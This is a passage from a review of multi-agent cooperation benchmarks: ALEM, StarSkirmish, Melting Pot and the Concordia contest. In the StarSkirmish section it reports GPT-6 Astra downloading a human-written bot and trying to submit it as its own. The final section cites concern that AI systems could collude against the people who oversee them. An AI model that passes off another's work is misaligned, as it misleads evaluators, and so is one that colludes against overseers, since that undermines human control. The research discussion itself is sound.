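The best trained agents earned 17.6% of the coordination reward after a billion steps of practice, almost the same as Gemini-3.1 Pro earned without any practice. Three of the researchers played one Hard session as a team and collected 22.1% of the total reward in only 455 steps, compared with 15.4% for Gemini-3.1 Pro over full episodes. One session by people who helped to design the game is not a fair measure of human ability, but it shows that much higher scores are possible. Both companies had newer models by October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini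 4 Argon, so these scores do not show the limit of current models.

General knowledge of the game was not enough for coordination. Gemma-4-31B earned 0.7% of the coordination reward when given only the rules of the original game, and 8.8% when also given ALEM's coordination rules and hints about which targets needed several agents. Much of the difficulty was therefore in recognising that a task needed a partner.

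Communication contributed more to coordination than memory or reasoning did, whereas in LLM-PySC2 it was unhelpful. Removing messages is a fairer test for language models than for most trained networks, because a prompt without messages is not unusual for them. But removing them doesn't show that the receivers used what the messages said, since writing a message may also help the sender plan. Swapping messages between episodes would show whether they did. *MASBench* (2026), another test of language-model teams with partial views, scores how much communication a team needs as well as how well it performs.

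Teams that combined different models made more progress on ordinary tasks than teams of copies, but earned less from coordination. One possible reason is that copies of a model tend to think alike. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested this in games with a single move and no messages. In most two-player games, copies of one model did better than a baseline calculated from equilibrium play, especially when they had to choose the same action. With several open-weight models, copies did worse than the baseline when they had to choose different actions. Soldiers that share one policy can have the same problem. In larger teams with three possible actions, most models fell below the baseline.

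### StarCraft bots written by models

In StarSkirmish, language models write programs that play StarCraft: Brood War, the predecessor of StarCraft II. Its organiser, Kai McPheeters, published results in September and October 2026. According to *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), each model has one hour to write a Protoss bot in C++. The model starts with a bot that only gathers resources, and it can play practice games, read reports on them and improve the code. When the hour ends, the bot plays without further help.

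In the October test, each of nine models wrote five bots. Every bot played 18 games against each of 13 opponents, which were ten competitive bots written by people and three simple demonstration bots. GPT-6 Astra had the highest win rate and GPT-6.1 Sol came second. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 followed, with win rates between 37% and 39%. Against the three strongest human-written bots, GPT-6 Astra's bots won only 7% of their games, or about 19 of 270.

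The ranking depends partly on the set-up. In the September test in *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026), every model used the same software tools, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 practically tied. In October, each model used its own company's tools and, where possible, more reasoning. McPheeters acknowledges that the one-hour limit also holds the models back, so they could do better than 7% with more time.

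The models that practised most against strong opponents generally scored highest, although Claude Fable 5.1 did well after practising almost entirely against weaker ones. A comparison of only nine models doesn't prove that harder practice caused the better scores.

In a separate match on October 2, GPT-6 Astra was struggling against Claude Opus 5.5 and a human-written bot called Pluto. *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that the model downloaded Stardust, one of the best human-written bots, and tried to enter it in place of its own. McPheeters restored the earlier code and let the model continue. The models in the October 15 test had no internet access, so they could not have downloaded a replacement.

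StarSkirmish tests programming much more than teamwork. Each bot commands its whole army without a partner, and the model that wrote it makes no decisions during the match. McPheeters presents the contest as a test of long reasoning and programming, and its scores do correlate with results on olympiad problems solved in C++. A version that tested teamwork would have two models each write a bot without seeing the other's code, then put both bots on the same side.

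### Grok and T1

On November 25, 2025, Elon Musk proposed that Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, play the best human team at League of Legends in 2026. League of Legends closely resembles Dota 2 and is also played by two teams of five. T1, the South Korean team that had just won its third world championship in a row, replied "We are ready, R U?", and a co-founder of Riot Games, the game's publisher, wrote "Let's discuss", according to TweakTown's *Elon Musk challenges the best League of Legends team to vs Grok*.

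GameRevolution's *Elon Musk wants LoL World 2025 champions to face his Grok AI* quotes two limits that Musk proposed for Grok. It would watch the monitor through a camera and see no more than a person with 20/20 vision, and it would react and click "no faster than human". Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) describes the second limit as average human ability, which would be stricter, since professionals are faster than average. Musk also said Grok would learn the game by reading and experimenting, without training data made for it.

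The camera would remove one of OpenAI Five's main advantages, its unrestricted view. The speed limit might matter less, because it stops a program from reacting too fast, and a language model that needs more than a second per decision reacts too slowly.

The proposal also left open whether the match would test teamwork. TweakTown assumed there would be five computers, each with a camera. If one model received all five camera feeds and controlled every character, Grok would be a single commander. If five copies of Grok each saw one screen and had to tell the others what they noticed, they would face much the same problem as T1's players.

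Financial News' *Faker, Let's Compete* (2025) gave the first quarter of 2026 as the expected date for Grok 5, and International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* later described the match as planned for that year. The match does not appear to have taken place by early December 2026.

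## Testing cooperation when interests conflict

The agents on a SMAC team share one reward, as do the players in Overcooked and Hanabi, so none of them can gain at a partner's expense. These games test whether agents can find a plan that works, but not whether they would keep to it if they could gain by breaking it. Dota 2 has the same limitation when every hero receives the team's average reward, and its two opposing teams have nothing to bargain over.

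Mixed-motive games, in which players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, are much more common than games of pure conflict. Dafoe and colleagues cite a classification of the 144 games in which two players each have two options and rank the four possible outcomes. In the great majority of these games, the players have at least some interest in common.

### One game with two kinds of reward

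In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The right-hand column of the table gives the individual payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues use. The middle column gives the payoffs when both players receive the average of their two payoffs.

| Choices | Shared reward (each player) | Individual rewards (player 1, player 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 1, 1 |
| Player 1 cooperates, player 2 defects | 0.5 | −0.5, 1.5 |
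| Player 1 defects, player 2 cooperates | 0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the other player does, cooperating earns a player 0.5 more than defecting under the shared reward, and 0.5 less under individual rewards. With individual rewards, two players who each follow their own interest therefore defect and get 0 each, although both could have had 1 by cooperating. Talking beforehand doesn't help, because a player who promises to cooperate still gains by breaking the promise.

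Sharing part of the reward weakens the temptation to defect. Under OpenAI Five's team spirit formula, the gain from defecting in this game is 0.5 − τ, so it disappears once τ reaches 0.5.

Repeating the game can also make cooperation the more rewarding choice. If the other player cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever, always cooperating earns 1/(1 − γ) in discounted reward, while defecting earns 1.5 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is better if the discount factor γ is above 1/3.

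*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) defines a *social dilemma* as a situation with this kind of tension between individual and collective rationality. In a video game, cooperating usually takes many steps, so researchers compare whole policies. They pair cooperative and selfish policies in every combination and check whether the average rewards form a dilemma like the one in the table.

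### Could Dota 2 be such a test?

People who play Dota 2 have conflicts with their team-mates. Only one hero gets the gold from a creep, two players may want the same role, and team-mates may blame each other for a defeat. A researcher could recreate the conflict over gold by rewarding each hero for its own gold and survival as well as for winning.

OpenAI Five's early training, with τ at 0.3, came close to this, but Berner and colleagues did not report how often a hero gave up gold that a team-mate could have used better. No published study seems to have used individual rewards in Dota 2 to test cooperation. Such a study would have to keep the individual rewards throughout and compare the heroes' choices with those of a team that shares all rewards.

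### Unfamiliar company

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes Melting Pot, a collection of games built partly to test cooperation when interests conflict. The games have two to sixteen players, each with its own limited view and its own reward. Some are games of pure conflict or pure common interest, and many are social dilemmas. In Clean Up, for example, players earn reward by harvesting fruit, which stops growing if a nearby river gets too dirty. Cleaning the river earns nothing, so each player has an incentive to leave it to the others.

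Melting Pot lets researchers train their agents in a game for as long as they like. It then tests these *focal* agents in the same game with *background* players they have never met. The background players have been trained in advance to behave in particular ways. In Clean Up, some always clean, some never do, and some clean only if others do. This variety makes Melting Pot a broader test than cross-play, which usually pairs agents that learned by the same method. The score is the average reward of the focal agents alone.

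In *visitor* mode, the focal agents are a minority and have to fit in with the majority's habits. In *resident* mode, they are the majority and have to keep cooperating when a few strangers join them. A third mode fills the game with copies of a single focal agent. An agent that never cleans can do very well as a lone visitor among players that always clean, but a population of such agents would soon run out of fruit.

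Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often coped worse with unfamiliar players than agents trained on their own reward. One possible reason is that an agent trained on the total can learn to spend all its time cleaning while its partners eat, and it then earns nothing among strangers who never clean. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) describes a related problem, in which some agents that share rewards stop doing their own task. In its experiments, groups whose members differed in how much they cared about others' rewards learned policies that generalised better than those learned by groups with identical preferences.

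*CoDreamer* (2024) used four Melting Pot games but gave every agent the sum of all the individual rewards and left out the tests with background players. This is a reasonable way to study communication within a team, but it removes any reason to defect, so a good result in a Melting Pot game does not always show how agents handle mixed motives.

### The 2023 contest and its winner

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) analyses a 2023 Melting Pot contest that more than 600 people entered. The contest used four games: Clean Up, an eight-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which sixteen players need to agree on which colour of berry to plant, and Territory: Rooms, in which nine players claim walls and can attack their neighbours. In the final evaluation, agents from 23 teams each played 80 episodes in each of 51 scenarios. Eight teams scored higher than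 the best earlier method.

The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each game instead of training its agents, and improved the rules by watching what went wrong. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, the team's agents in Clean Up first lined up along the west wall. At step 35, the two closest to the water became cleaners and the others harvested fruit. In Territory: Rooms, the agents began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots, and classed any neighbour that did not follow it as an outsider. They then attacked outsiders, preferably when those outsiders had just fired and could not yet fire again.

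These rules worked with unfamiliar players, but only in the games they were written for. Even the test with unfamiliar players was easier than it seems, because teams received scores on 12 of the 51 scenarios before the final and could adjust their agents in response. Trivedi and colleagues also suspect that the final scenarios resembled the practice ones too closely. The top two teams did extremely well in a few games and badly in others, so a high average did not mean their agents cooperated well in general.

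Teams with high scores also tended to leave the background players with low rewards. In one recording, two focal agents killed the only background player and then shared the territory. The scoring encouraged this because it ranked teams by the focal agents' reward alone, although Leibo and colleagues had suggested in 2021 that researchers also measure the background players' reward. Suppose three players would earn 10 each if they left one another alone, but two of them can kill the third and earn 13 each. Killing the third player raises the contest score from 10 to 13 but lowers the total for all three from 30 to 26.

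Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, re-analysed the results to find out which abilities the entries had. The contest's organisers had labelled each scenario with the social skills it required, such as reciprocity or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues used these labels to estimate how well each entry did when a skill was needed and when it wasn't. The entries with the highest scores stood out mainly when none of these skills was needed, and some entries with lower scores were better at reciprocity and following conventions. The estimates are rough, because few scenarios required some of the skills and the labels predicted some entries' scores poorly. But they fit the other evidence that a team could win this contest without being especially good at cooperating.

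### Language models that have to negotiate

The successor contest, held in 2024, used Concordia, a system in which language-model agents describe in ordinary sentences what they want to do and another program, the *game master*, decides what happens. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted final agents. All the agents ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote only the code around it, which managed the agent's memory and specified what the model should consider before acting.

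The agents faced five kinds of situation. They haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends who preferred different ones, negotiated an alliance between two villages, and played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma after a chance to talk. In the fifth, they acted as workers deciding whether to strike. If enough of them strike, the boss raises everyone's wages, but a worker who stays at work gets paid in the meantime.

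The average score was 0.43, on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five entries clearly beat the baseline, called the "rational agent". Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in situations that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

The five entries with the highest Elo ratings and the baseline then played in a final in which they met one another.

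| Entry | Elo rating in the first phase | Elo rating in the final |
|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1,588 | 1,433 |
| Fluffyagent | 1,577 | 1,538 |
| Super agent | 1,566 | 1,476 |
| CGCal | 1,564 | 1,561 |
| Loss aversion agent | 1,562 | 1,533 |
| Baseline | 1,477 | 1,459 |

MegaMind, which chose among several "expert" personalities to suit its opponents, fell from first place to last, and CGCal won the final. CGCal's designer had instructed it to look for common ground among the other agents while still considering its own expected profit. The change at the top is smaller than it looks, because a 24-point lead in the first phase corresponds to winning only about 53% of the time. MegaMind's fall below the baseline is harder to dismiss, although three other ranking methods placed it fourth of the six.

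Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher in the practice situations than in the 14 new ones used for the evaluation. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this may reflect overfitting rather than a limit on what language models can do. The model was also small even for 2024, and participants often found that an agent said one thing and did another. The results are therefore weak evidence about the leading models of 2026, but better evidence about testing, because they show how much an agent's rank can depend on who else is playing.

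The agents with the lowest scores were particularly bad at discouraging antisocial behaviour. Punishment is one way to discourage it, and newer work such as *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) studies this approach. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, any penalty of more than 0.5 for defecting makes cooperation the better choice. But if punishing others reduces a player's own reward, each player would prefer somebody else to do it, which creates another dilemma.

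### When cooperation harms others

The two agents that killed their neighbour in Territory: Rooms cooperated well with each other. Dafoe and colleagues warn that better cooperation can similarly harm people outside the group. Criminals benefit from reputation systems, for instance, and bidders at an auction can agree to keep prices low. Pricing programs at competing companies may learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages. Skills needed for cooperation can also help an agent coerce others. An agent that understands what others want may see how to exploit them, and if it can make believable promises, it can also make believable threats. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), which presents a test of cooperation among language models, acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to give AI systems such skills without also making it easier for them to collude against the people who oversee them.

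Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless expect large and widely shared improvements in cooperative skill to do more good than harm. By definition, cooperation benefits those who take part, and if most people can take part, the benefits should often outweigh the harm to outsiders. They also argue that improvements in coercion tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train harder end up about evenly matched, whereas improvements in cooperation add up. Finally, they argue from history that larger cooperative groups, from multicellular organisms to states, have tended to do better than smaller rivals. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) adds that AI systems that cooperate well could act together to restrain one that seeks power.

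The cancelling-out argument assumes that both sides improve at a similar rate. Melting Pot cannot test this, because its background players do not learn, so they never catch up with the agents that exploit them. The historical argument is also less reassuring than it sounds. Dafoe and colleagues think that competition between groups probably drove the growth of larger ones, and the losing groups may have suffered badly. The case for broad benefits is plausible, but it depends heavily on who gets the new skills and how quickly.

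Dafoe and colleagues suggest prioritizing skills that are more useful for cooperation than for coercion. A contract that takes effect only if everyone agrees to it is harder to use as a threat than a commitment one side can make alone. Researchers can also test for harm directly by running the same game with and without the trained agents and comparing the other players' rewards.
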